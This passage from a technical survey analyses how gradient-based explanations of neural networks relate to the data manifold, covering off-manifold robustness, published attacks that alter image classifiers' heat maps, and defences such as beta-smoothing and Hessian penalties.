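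$$w_{\text{off}}^{(T)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, w_{\text{off}}^{(0)} .$$

Take $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, which gives a factor of 0.999 per step. After 1,000 steps, 37 percent of the off-manifold part is left, and the weights are about $(0.61, 0.39)$. After 5,000 steps less than 1 percent is left, and the weights are about $(0.502, 0.498)$. The tangential fraction is 0.86 without decay, 0.98 after 1,000 steps with it, and almost exactly 1 after 5,000. (These numbers ignore a slight shrinkage of the tangent part, which the data mostly counteract.)

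The product $\eta\lambda$ of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient determines how fast the off-manifold part shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.0005$ and 100,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves 0.7 percent of it, but a learning rate of 0.0001 leaves 99.5 percent. So knowing that a network was trained with weight decay doesn't tell you whether the decay had time to work. Smaller starting weights also reduce the off-manifold part. If the thermometer model starts at $(0.07, 0.01)$, it ends at $(0.53, 0.47)$ without weight decay.

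All this holds for plain gradient descent, with or without random batches. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately. In the loan example, gradient descent changes the income and tax weights in the ratio 1 to 0.4, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. That step, along $(1, 1)$, has a component off the plane of real applicants. Adam can therefore create off-manifold weights where there were none.

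Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, carry the argument over to a simple neural network. Its score is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

with $m$ hidden units and output weights $u_i$ fixed at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The data lie in a $d$-dimensional linear subspace. Each training step adds multiples of training inputs to the vectors $w_i$, so their off-manifold parts again keep their random starting values. At a real input, the gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the $k$ active units, those with $w_i\cdot x \ge 0$. Which units are active depends only on the tangent parts of the $w_i$, and the off-manifold parts add up like independent random vectors. With standard starting weights, and with probability at least $1 - e^{-(D-d)/16}$, the off-manifold part of the gradient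 has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(D-d)}{2\,m\,D}}$$

and at most twice that. For images with 784 pixels in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half of the units active, this gives a length between 0.49 and 0.98. The labels and the number of training examples make no difference.

If the pixel values have a typical size of 1, a 784-pixel image has a length of about 28. If the score were linear, a step of length 5 along this off-manifold gradient would change it by roughly 2.5 to 5, which is enough to overturn a prediction made with 90 percent confidence. Melamed and colleagues also prove that one off-manifold direction works for every real input, but only if $D-d \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2D)$. This condition allows at most three hidden units for 784 pixels, and about 200 for ImageNet images. They call it a technical limitation of their proof, and the bound on the gradient holds without it.

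Their upper bound shrinks in proportion to the scale of the starting weights, and weight decay multiplies it by the same factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ as in the linear model. They tested the effect of the starting scale with a three-layer network and MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller starting weights in the first layer meant that attacks off the subspace needed larger changes to the input, but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

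### Curved data

When data lie in a subspace through the origin, the tangent space is the same at every point and contains all the training inputs. This is not true of a curved manifold. For example, points on the unit circle span the whole plane, so gradient descent can move the weights in every direction, and no component stays fixed at its starting value.

When the data lie on a circle, weight decay no longer favours tangent gradients. Suppose the target at each point is its second coordinate, $x_2$. The linear model with weights $(0,1)$ fits perfectly, and weight decay only shortens its weight vector slightly. At the point $(0,1)$, however, the tangent direction is $(1,0)$, so the gradient is entirely off-manifold. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

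Bordt and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that good performance doesn't guarantee alignment. Their data manifold is a closed curve that runs parallel to the first input axis for half of its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. An input's class is the sign of its first coordinate, and the data leave a thin gap around zero. In an infinitely wide two-layer network, the classifier with the largest margin between the classes uses only the first coordinate. It makes no test errors, and its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. The gradient is therefore tangent to the manifold on just under half of the data and perpendicular to it on nearly half.

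Where the gradient is perpendicular to the curve, small realistic changes don't affect the score, because only features unrelated to the class vary along the curve there. The classifier is the best possible one for this task, so the perpendicular gradient isn't a flaw of training. The theorem rules out any general argument that accurate classifiers must have gradients aligned with the data manifold, though it doesn't show that photographs behave like this curve.

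### Tangential fractions in trained networks

Measuring alignment requires knowing the tangent directions, so Bordt and colleagues generated data for which these are known. They trained a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that can also generate new images) with 10 latent numbers on MNIST digits. They then generated new digits from random latent numbers and labeled them with a separate classifier. Every generated digit lies exactly on the surface that the decoder produces, and the decoder's derivatives with respect to its 10 inputs span the tangent space. A small convolutional network trained on these images classified more than 99 percent of the test images correctly.

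| Attribution on the generated digits | Mean tangential fraction | Tangent share of squared length | Off-manifold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 1% | 99% |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 10% | 90% |
| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 16% | 84% |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% | 54% |

The table gives shares of squared length, which are easier to interpret than the fractions because the tangent and off-manifold shares add up to 100 percent. Each share is the square of the mean fraction, which is slightly lower than the true average share because the fractions vary from image to image. An ordinary gradient, with no adversary involved, has ten times as much of its squared length in the tangent space as a random vector would, but 90 percent of its squared length still lies off the manifold. Some of the off-manifold part may not affect predictions even away from the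 data, because Bordt and colleagues differentiate the raw class score, which can contain a shift common to all classes.

They repeated the measurement on five more datasets. One is the enlarged version of the same digits, again with a known manifold. For the other four (handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina), they passed real images through an ordinary autoencoder, trained the classifiers on the reconstructions and took the tangent space from the decoder. In their plots, the average fraction of the gradient's length in the tangent space is above the random baseline on all six datasets, but sometimes only slightly. For the CIFAR-10 attributions in their user study, the average fraction was 0.27, where chance would give 0.22, or 7 percent against 5 percent in squared length.

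The X-ray result is less certain than it looks because Bordt and colleagues state a baseline of 0.20, while their figures of 57,344 pixels and 7,168 latent dimensions give 0.35. The lower baseline would match the dimensions if each grey image entered the network as three identical colour channels, which is common with networks first trained on ImageNet. The plots in the 2023 version of their paper show fractions between about 0.15 and 0.40 for this dataset, so with a baseline of 0.35 most of the attributions would be no closer to the manifold than random vectors.

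Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and input times gradient mostly had higher fractions than the plain gradient, but their order varied. Input times gradient had the highest fraction on the small generated digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on the letters and both medical datasets. On the small digits, the order was the same in nine of ten repetitions, each with a new autoencoder, new data and a new classifier. In the tenth, no method had a higher fraction than the plain gradient. Part of the advantage of input times gradient probably comes from the image rather than the network, because multiplying by the pixel value sets the attribution to zero wherever the image is black, and a digit's black background hardly changes along the manifold.

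During training, the fraction started at chance level, rose quickly in the first steps and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Training on random labels also aligned the gradients with the manifold at first, so some of the alignment must have come from the images alone.

The linear model explains where the fraction starts and why it rises, because random weights have a random direction and each update adds a combination of training images. The model can't explain the fall, since on flat data the fraction can only drop if the tangent part itself shrinks. Curvature may be the reason, because later updates are still built from training images, but on a curved manifold those images don't lie in the tangent space of the input whose gradient we want to explain.

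All these networks are convolutional and come from a 2022 experiment on small or medium-sized images, in which two of the six manifolds were artificial. The measurements show that accurate networks can have large off-manifold gradients, but they don't indicate how large the effect is in transformers, which have since become common.

### Whether aligned attributions explain more

Bordt and colleagues proposed that attributions are more "structured and explanatory" the closer they are to the tangent space. They tested this on 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning. In 600 comparisons between the tangent and off-manifold parts of an attribution, the students called the tangent part more structured 580 times and were undecided the other 20 times. When they compared two whole attributions for the same digit, they preferred the one with the higher fraction in the tangent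 space 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions were close, at 0.38 and 0.32. On CIFAR-10, 217 of 300 answers favoured input times gradient as the map that better highlighted the object, and 36 favoured the gradient.

The first of these results almost follows from the construction. Any vector in the tangent space is a combination of small deformations of a digit, so it has a visible shape whatever the network does. The CIFAR-10 result has a similar weakness, because input times gradient contains the picture itself as a factor. The closest test of the hypothesis is the comparison of whole attributions, where the students preferred the more aligned one in about 69 percent of the decided cases. The students were not asked whether a map described the network correctly, and they could not have known.

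The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark is meant to measure the correctness of attributions without human judges. It deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and records how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means the deleted pixels carried more information. On the generated digits, input times gradient did best among the attributions, which agrees with its high tangential fraction.

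Bordt and colleagues also ranked the pixels without using the network, by the length of each pixel axis's projection onto the tangent space. This ranking scored better on ROAR than all the attributions. Since a ranking made without the network can't be the best explanation of it, ROAR scores on this dataset must mostly reflect how well a method identifies where the digits vary. Bordt and colleagues point out that the ranking would fail on images with an extra object that is irrelevant to the class. They treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

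### Off-manifold robustness

Adversarial training had by far the largest effect in the table. For each training image, this method searches within a small radius for the change that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the correct label for the changed image. Researchers had already noticed that the gradients of networks trained this way look like outlines of the objects in the image, a property called perceptually aligned gradients. Starting from noise and following the gradient can even produce rough images of a class.

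Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trace this to off-manifold robustness. Let $u$ be random noise of the same strength in every direction and $u_{\text{off}}$ its off-manifold part. They define

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} .$$

A small $\rho$ means that off-manifold noise contributes little to the total change in the output. For very weak noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in output is approximately $\nabla f\cdot u$. Its mean square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ for the full noise and $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f - P\nabla f\rVert^2$ for the off-manifold part. As the noise goes to zero, therefore,

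$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\nabla f - P\nabla f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} = 1 - (\text{tangential fraction})^2 .$$

For the generated digits, $\rho$ is 0.90 for the ordinary network and 0.54 after adversarial training. The equivalence is a mathematical identity between two measures of the same vector. It doesn't explain why robust training would turn that vector towards the manifold, since the usual penalties apply equally in all directions.

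Srinivas and colleagues answer with a decomposition. Suppose the training objective contains a penalty $\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ on the length of the gradient. By Pythagoras it splits into

$$\lambda\lVert P\nabla f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \nabla f - P\nabla f\rVert^2 .$$

The classification loss opposes the penalty on the on-manifold part of the gradient, because the score has to change along the manifold to tell the classes apart. It doesn't oppose the penalty on the off-manifold part, because it depends only on outputs at real inputs. The extension theorem supports this, since it guarantees a function with the same outputs on the data and no off-manifold gradient. Adversarial training also penalises long gradients, because an adversary who may change an input by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of its gradient. However, a real network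 can't adjust the two parts of the gradient independently, and Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof.

They tested the idea on ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images and a 128-dimensional tangent space from an autoencoder. They gradually increased the strength of three kinds of robust training and measured how much the output changed after random steps of equal length on and off the manifold. The pattern was the same each time, and they divide it into three regimes.

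With little or no penalty, the networks were accurate, but their outputs changed more under off-manifold steps than under tangent ones (weak robustness). A stronger penalty reduced the off-manifold changes, while the tangent changes stayed roughly constant and accuracy stayed high. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime Bayes-aligned, after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true distribution of each class. Beyond that point, the tangent changes shrank too and accuracy fell steeply (excessive robustness). The decomposition predicts this order, because accuracy depends on the tangent part and not on the off-manifold part.

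The weak regime is hard to reconcile with the fractions that Bordt and colleagues measured. For a tiny step of fixed length, the mean squared change is $\lVert P\nabla f\rVert^2/d$ in a random tangent direction and $\lVert\nabla f-P\nabla f\rVert^2/(D-d)$ in a random off-manifold direction. The tangent value is larger exactly when the tangential fraction exceeds its chance level, $\sqrt{d/D}$. A network with a fraction above chance is therefore less sensitive, on average, to off-manifold steps than to tangent steps of the same length. On the generated digits, a tangent step changes the ordinary network's score about 3 times as much as an off-manifold step does, and the adversarially trained network's score about 9 times as much. By the same reasoning, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a fraction of 0.27 should be slightly more sensitive to tangent steps, but Srinivas and colleagues found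 the opposite.

Both findings can be correct. Bordt and colleagues differentiated the raw scores of a VGG16 network trained on reconstructed images, while Srinivas and colleagues took finite steps and measured the output probabilities of a ResNet18. A network may react weakly to an infinitesimal amount of pixel noise and strongly to a visible amount. The identity between robustness and alignment covers only the first case, so a gradient close to the tangent space doesn't guarantee that the network behaves sensibly a short distance from the data.

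### The object and its background

Being tangent to the data manifold is still a weak requirement for an explanation. In photographs of cats and dogs, the background can change as realistically as the animal, so both kinds of change are tangent directions, but only the animal matters for the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a mask to split each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. They argue that good gradients lie on the signal manifold, the set of possible signals.

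Their argument uses the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier's log-probability:

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

If $\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$ has the same values on the background pixels for every class $j$, those values cancel, and only the gradient on the animal is left.

The definition of a distractor does not guarantee this cancellation. For example, if one microphone records a spoken word plus a hum and a second records only the hum, the second recording is a distractor because it is independent of the word. But the best classifier subtracts it from the first recording, so the gradient with respect to the second recording is nonzero. The cancellation does hold if signal and distractor are also independent of each other within each class. In photographs they often are not, because light that falls on the background also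 falls on the animal.

To test this directly, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor. An ordinary ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training increased the difference considerably. The result supports their view, although the letter is always the same and fully separate from the digit. They also name cases where the distinction between signal and distractor is not meaningful. In plain MNIST, everything informative is signal, and in a dataset with many varied classes, even the background may help identify the class.

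Most of their evidence on perceptual alignment doesn't distinguish between the two manifolds. They compared a network's gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the data distribution's score, $\nabla\log p(x)$ or $\nabla\log p(x\mid y)$, and judged the similarity with a measure that imitates human vision. The similarity was highest in the Bayes-aligned regime on CIFAR-10, and among robust ImageNet networks it also rose with robustness. But the score is a direction that makes the whole picture more probable, background included. The comparison therefore shows that the gradients resemble realistic image changes, but it is much weaker evidence that they pick out the object.

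### An older explanation from implicit densities

Before this work, Srinivas and Fleuret had asked why ordinary gradients look meaningful at all, given that a common shift of the class scores can change them arbitrarily. They proposed reading a classifier as a model of the images themselves. If all classes are equally common, one can define an implicit density for each class,

$$p_\theta(x\mid y=i) \propto e^{z_i(x)},$$

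where $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives back the softmax probabilities, and the gradient of a score becomes the gradient of a log-density. Their hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit density resembles the true density of the data.

They tested this by deliberately changing the resemblance in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used score matching, a technique for fitting densities through their gradients, to try to increase the resemblance, and a reversed version of the objective to try to reduce it. They trained another network with only a penalty on the gradient's length. To check the implicit densities, they generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often an independently trained classifier recognised the intended class.

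| Network | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradients of the networks with score matching or the length penalty were also visibly cleaner, and those of the reversed version were the noisiest. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the length penalty did better than score matching at a task only score matching was designed for. One reason may be that the score-matching objective also contains the squared gradient length. A simpler explanation is off-manifold robustness, in which shortening the gradients mainly removes their off-manifold part, whether or not the network models a density. The ordinary network also fits the density explanation badly, because its implicit density was higher for noisy images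 than for real ones.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ranked pixels by their gradients, replaced the least important ones with the image's mean value, and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the networks trained with score matching or the length penalty identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. As with ROAR, a gradient's score on this test seems to depend at least as much on the information it carries about the images as on its faithfulness to the network being explained.

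The density and manifold hypotheses agree for data that lie exactly on a manifold surrounded by a noise band of even density. Bordt and colleagues prove that the true log-density then has a purely tangent gradient, so a classifier that matched it would too. With Gaussian noise, the hypotheses agree only at points exactly on the manifold. At a distance $r$ from it, the log-density has an off-manifold slope of $r/\sigma^2$. In 1,014 off-manifold dimensions with $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noisy image lies about 3.2 from the manifold, where the slope is about 320, so a classifier with a perfect implicit density would have a very large off-manifold gradient there. Bordt and colleagues suggest comparing the classifier's gradient with that of $\log\big(p(x\mid i)/p(x)\big)$ instead, where the steep term cancels because it is the same for every class. The gradient of the part of the density that helps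 to tell classes apart should then be tangent, as in the Bayes-optimal classifier.

### Robust training as a remedy

Adversarial training raised the tangential fraction of the gradient on all four datasets for which Bordt and colleagues plotted the comparison. On the digits, it also prevented the decline in that fraction that occurred during ordinary training, but about 54 percent of the gradient's squared length still lay off the manifold.

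The remedy yields explanations of a different network from the one someone wanted to understand. A robust network may rely on different features from the ordinary one, in which case its cleaner gradients give no information about the ordinary network's decisions. This is acceptable for a developer who plans for explanations from the start and deploys the robust network. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use the remedy, and a bank that wants to hide its criteria has no reason to train a model this way.

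In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the penalty on gradient length also lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and score matching lowered it by 5.8, though Srinivas and Fleuret report that other settings for score matching did better. Srinivas and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in the middle regime on CIFAR-10, which suggests choosing the penalty's strength by where tangent sensitivity begins to fall. Finding that point requires an estimate of the tangent space, and such estimates are uncertain for large photographs.

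Alignment doesn't guarantee stability either, since a small change to the input can turn a tangent gradient toward a different tangent direction. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues reported that adversarially trained networks had more stable attributions on smaller datasets, but that this advantage disappeared on larger ones. They also found that the usual measure exaggerates instability because it counts how many of the most important pixels stay the same under attack, so a shift by one pixel counts as a complete miss. When they allowed a tolerance of one pixel, the overlap for ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST rose from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent. Some of the apparent fragility on these small datasets was therefore a slight shift of the heat map, which leaves less instability for adversarial training to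 correct.

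## Small input changes and the curvature of the model

The manipulated loan model has the same gradient for every applicant, so altering an application slightly cannot change the gradient explanation. Input manipulation depends on how much the gradient differs between nearby inputs with almost the same score. A model can therefore have very misleading off-manifold gradients and still be immune to input manipulation.

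This brings in a second surface, which is easy to confuse with the data manifold. The constant-output surface is the set of all inputs to which the model gives one particular score $c$:

$$S = \{x : f(x) = c\}.$$

The data manifold $M$ depends only on the data, and $S$ depends only on the model. $S$ is defined by one equation, which removes one dimension, so it has $D-1$ dimensions. For an MNIST image, $S$ has 783 dimensions, far more than any of the estimates for $M$.

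The gradient is perpendicular to $S$ at every point, because the score doesn't change along $S$, but it can be at any angle to $M$. For the model that outputs the first thermometer's reading, the inputs with a score of 20 form the vertical line $x_1 = 20$, and the data form the diagonal. The lines cross at $(20, 20)$, the only realistic input with that score. In higher dimensions, the overlap of $S$ and $M$ usually has $d-1$ dimensions and contains all the realistic inputs with the same score. An adversary who wants to preserve the score must stay close to $S$ but can leave $M$.

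### Attacks on explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the perturbation that changes an attribution most while the predicted class stays the same and no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. Their algorithm takes 300 small steps, each of which increases a measure of change in the heat map, such as how far its centre of mass has moved. They attacked the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with a reference value. They found perturbations that greatly changed the heat maps without changing the label, both on CIFAR-10 and on 512 ImageNet photographs. But the predicted class's score can fall a long way before the label changes, so some of the difference between two heat maps could reflect a real difference in how the network processes the two images.

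Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, required the network's whole output to stay nearly the same, and they aimed for a specific false explanation. With $g(x)$ for the output, $h(x)$ for the explanation and $h^t$ for the target, they minimised

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

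by gradient descent on the pixels of the altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$. No term limits the size of the perturbation. It presumably stays small because the search takes small steps and starts from the original image.

Networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$, pose a technical problem. The slope of such a unit is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and the search gets no information about how the gradient will change. Both groups therefore replaced ReLU during the search with softplus,

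$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big),$$

a smooth function that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They then tested the finished images on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on a trained VGG-16 network, using 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods. The methods were the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation (which drops negative signals on the way back through the network) and pattern attribution (which multiplies the weights by learned patterns). In each run, they picked two random test images and altered one so that its heat map would resemble the other's. In one example, the altered picture of a dog has the heat map of a picture of a cat.

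Every altered image kept its class, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. The new heat maps closely resembled the targets, and the altered images the originals, by all three similarity measures. They report comparable results for three other network architectures. They show only two examples for CIFAR-10, both with LRP.

### Curvature and how fast an explanation can turn

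If the gradient turns while the output stays the same, the constant-output surface $S$ must bend. For $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the constant-output curves are circles and the gradient points straight out from the centre. Moving a distance $s$ along a circle of radius $r$ turns the gradient by $s/r$ radians, so the explanation turns at a rate equal to the circle's curvature, $1/r$. Moving a distance of 0.1 turns the gradient by 0.6 degrees on a circle of radius 10, but by 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

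In higher dimensions, $S$ has $D-1$ principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. Let $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ be the gradient scaled to length one, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. When a point moves along $S$, $n$ changes at most $|\kappa_{\max}|$ times as fast as the point moves, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood. Adding this up along the shortest path on $S$ from $x$ to $x'$, whose length is $d_S(x,x')$, gives Dombrowski and colleagues' bound:

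$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \le |\kappa_{\max}|\; d_S(x,x') \le \beta C\; d_S(x,x').$$

The second inequality applies to networks with softplus units. The curvature of $S$ in a given direction is the second derivative of the score in that direction divided by the length of the gradient. Softplus has a second derivative of at most $\beta/4$, so the second derivatives of the whole network can't exceed $\beta$ times a number that depends on its weights. Dividing by a lower limit on the gradient's length gives the bound $\beta C$.

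The constant $C$ contains products of the sizes of all the weight matrices, and these products are usually far larger than the real curvature. The bound is therefore more useful for finding ways to reduce fragility than as a guarantee. The distance $d_S$ is measured along the surface $S$, so two almost identical images can be far apart if $S$ is folded. The theorem applies only to the gradient explanation, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar for methods like LRP because their experiments gave similar results.

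For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite and so is the bound. The surface $S$ then consists of flat pieces joined at sharp kinks, and the gradient is constant on each piece, as Sarpong and Commey point out. A small network shows what happens at a kink:

$$f(x) = \max\!\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\,0\Big) + \max\!\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2},\,0\Big).$$

At $(1, 0.99)$ both units are active and the gradient is $(1.41, 0)$, so the second feature seems irrelevant. At $(0.99, 1.01)$ only the first unit is active and the gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$, so both features seem equally important. The score is 1.41 at both points, which are 0.02 apart. Sarpong and Commey add that such changes in the gradient can be made arbitrarily large, but this can't be true of a fixed ReLU network, because it has finitely many flat pieces and therefore finitely many gradients.

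### Smoothing the explanation

Since the bound is proportional to $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues propose $\beta$-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy in which softplus with a small $\beta$, around 1, replaces every ReLU. When they lowered $\beta$ for manipulated images, the original heat maps reappeared. An adversary who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed method. In 100 such attacks with $\beta = 0.8$, the heat maps were mostly much further from their targets than without smoothing, even though the perturbations were about as large or slightly larger.

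SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and for a single unit the two methods can be identical. The gradient of $\max(w\cdot x, 0)$ is $w$ when $w\cdot x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Averaged over noisy copies of the input, it becomes $w$ times the share of copies that activate the unit. If the noise along $w$ has a logistic distribution with scale $1/\beta$ (a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$), that share is

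$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\, w\cdot x/\lVert w\rVert}},$$

and $w$ times this number is exactly the gradient of a softplus unit with parameter $\beta/\lVert w\rVert$. There is no such proof for deep networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the heat maps looked similar and that the two methods were about equally robust. $\beta$-smoothing needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

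The drawback of smoothing is that the explanation describes a different function from the one that made the prediction. At $z = 0$, softplus with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.69 where ReLU gives 0, and these differences can build up over many layers. With small $\beta$, gradient maps also resembled those of LRP and guided backpropagation. Earlier studies had found that some methods in this family produce attractive maps that hardly depend on the model's weights, so a more stable map isn't necessarily more accurate.

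### Training networks with less curvature

The alternative is to change the network itself. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. The gradient's total change between two inputs is the sum of $H$ times each small step along any path between them. If the size of $H$ never exceeds $H^*$, a straight path gives

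$$\lVert\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\rVert \le H^*\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

This bound uses the ordinary distance between the two images, so folds in $S$ no longer matter. It also doesn't require the score to stay exactly constant.

They reduce the Hessian $H$ in three ways: weight decay, training with softplus units, and adding a penalty $\zeta\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ to the training loss, where $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than 9 million entries, but the penalty doesn't require computing them all. If $v$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, then $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ on average, and $Hv$ is the gradient of the single number $v\cdot\nabla f$. Using one random vector per image, they estimated the Hessian's size with an error of about 6 percent.

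To test these networks, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent of the pixel range to the CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the average correlation between the gradient explanations before and after the noise was added.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation | Size of Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75% | 0.32 | not defined |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 | not defined |
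| Softplus ($\beta = 10$) | 85.61% | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, Hessian penalty | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21 |
| Softplus, weight decay | 88.84% | 0.49 | 92 |
| Softplus, weight decay, Hessian penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 | 18 |
| The same with a penalty 100 times as strong | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3 |

The Hessian penalty accounts for most of the improvement. With it, the correlation is 0.73 with or without weight decay, which mainly improves accuracy. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation also rose from 0.53 in the plain ReLU network to 0.82 in the network with all three measures, and for LRP it rose from 0.91 to 0.98.

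Random noise is a much weaker test than a search for the worst perturbation. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran optimised attacks against networks trained with the same defences. They measured the percentage of the most important features that remained so after the attack, using the top 50 for images and the top 8 for two tabular datasets, Adult (census data) and Bank.

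| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Adult | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| Weight decay | 59.1 | 64.2 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| Softplus | 62.9 | 67.2 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| Hessian penalty | 85.2 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 78.4 |
| Larger gaps | 82.8 | 67.3 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Larger gaps and Hessian penalty | 85.7 | 75.0 | 92.1 | 80.4 |

Weight decay did not help on either image set, although it had helped against random noise. The Hessian penalty helped a lot on images but not on the tabular records.

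The last two rows are Chen and colleagues' own method, which rewards a network for keeping a wide gap between the importance of the top features and that of the rest. Suppose feature $i$ has a larger gradient entry than feature $j$. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between them by $(H_i - H_j)\cdot\delta$, where $H_i$ is the $i$-th row of the Hessian. To swap the two features, an adversary therefore needs a perturbation of length at least

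$$\frac{\partial f/\partial x_i - \partial f/\partial x_j}{\lVert H_i - H_j\rVert}.$$

A Hessian penalty shrinks the denominator, but the ranking may be no more stable if the penalty also brings the two importances closer together. Rewarding wider gaps encourages the network to concentrate importance on a few features, whether or not the task requires it.

### How the Hessian connects the two surfaces

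None of these bounds mentions the data manifold. To bring it in, start from the first-order approximation

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta .$$

As before, $P$ keeps the tangent part of a vector, and $Q = I - P$ keeps the off-manifold part. Splitting both the perturbation and the resulting change in this way gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{change in the tangent part:}\quad & PHP\,\delta + PHQ\,\delta,\\
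\text{change in the off-manifold part:}\quad & QHP\,\delta + QHQ\,\delta .
\end{aligned}$$

Tangent-space projection, which removes the off-manifold component of an attribution, deletes the second line. It leaves the first line unchanged, including the term $PHQ\,\delta$, through which an off-manifold perturbation changes the tangent part of the explanation. This term remains because projection is applied to the attribution method's output, not to the perturbed input.

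The thermometers show how bad this can be. Measure both readings as differences from the average room temperature, so that real data still satisfy $x_1 = x_2$, and take the model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 50\,(x_1^2 - x_2^2).$$

On real data the last term is zero, so the model adds the two readings, and its gradient at $(0,0)$ is $(1, 1)$. Lowering the first reading by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 is a purely off-manifold perturbation. It leaves the score at 0 but changes the gradient to $(-1,-1)$, so both readings seem to push the score down. Both gradients lie along the diagonal, so projection changes neither. Moving the altered input back to the diagonal before explaining it would work here, because that undoes the perturbation.

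On flat data, a model's scores at real inputs determine $PHP$, because this block contains only second derivatives along the data, but they leave the other blocks free. The block $QHP$, the transpose of $PHQ$, describes how the off-manifold part of the gradient changes from one real input to the next, and the extension theorem allows that part to vary in any smooth way. In the example, the gradient at a real reading $(x,x)$ is $(1+100x,\,1-100x)$, and its off-manifold part grows quickly along the diagonal. So the freedom that makes model manipulation possible also allows a network to be vulnerable to input manipulation, though it doesn't mean training produces such a network.

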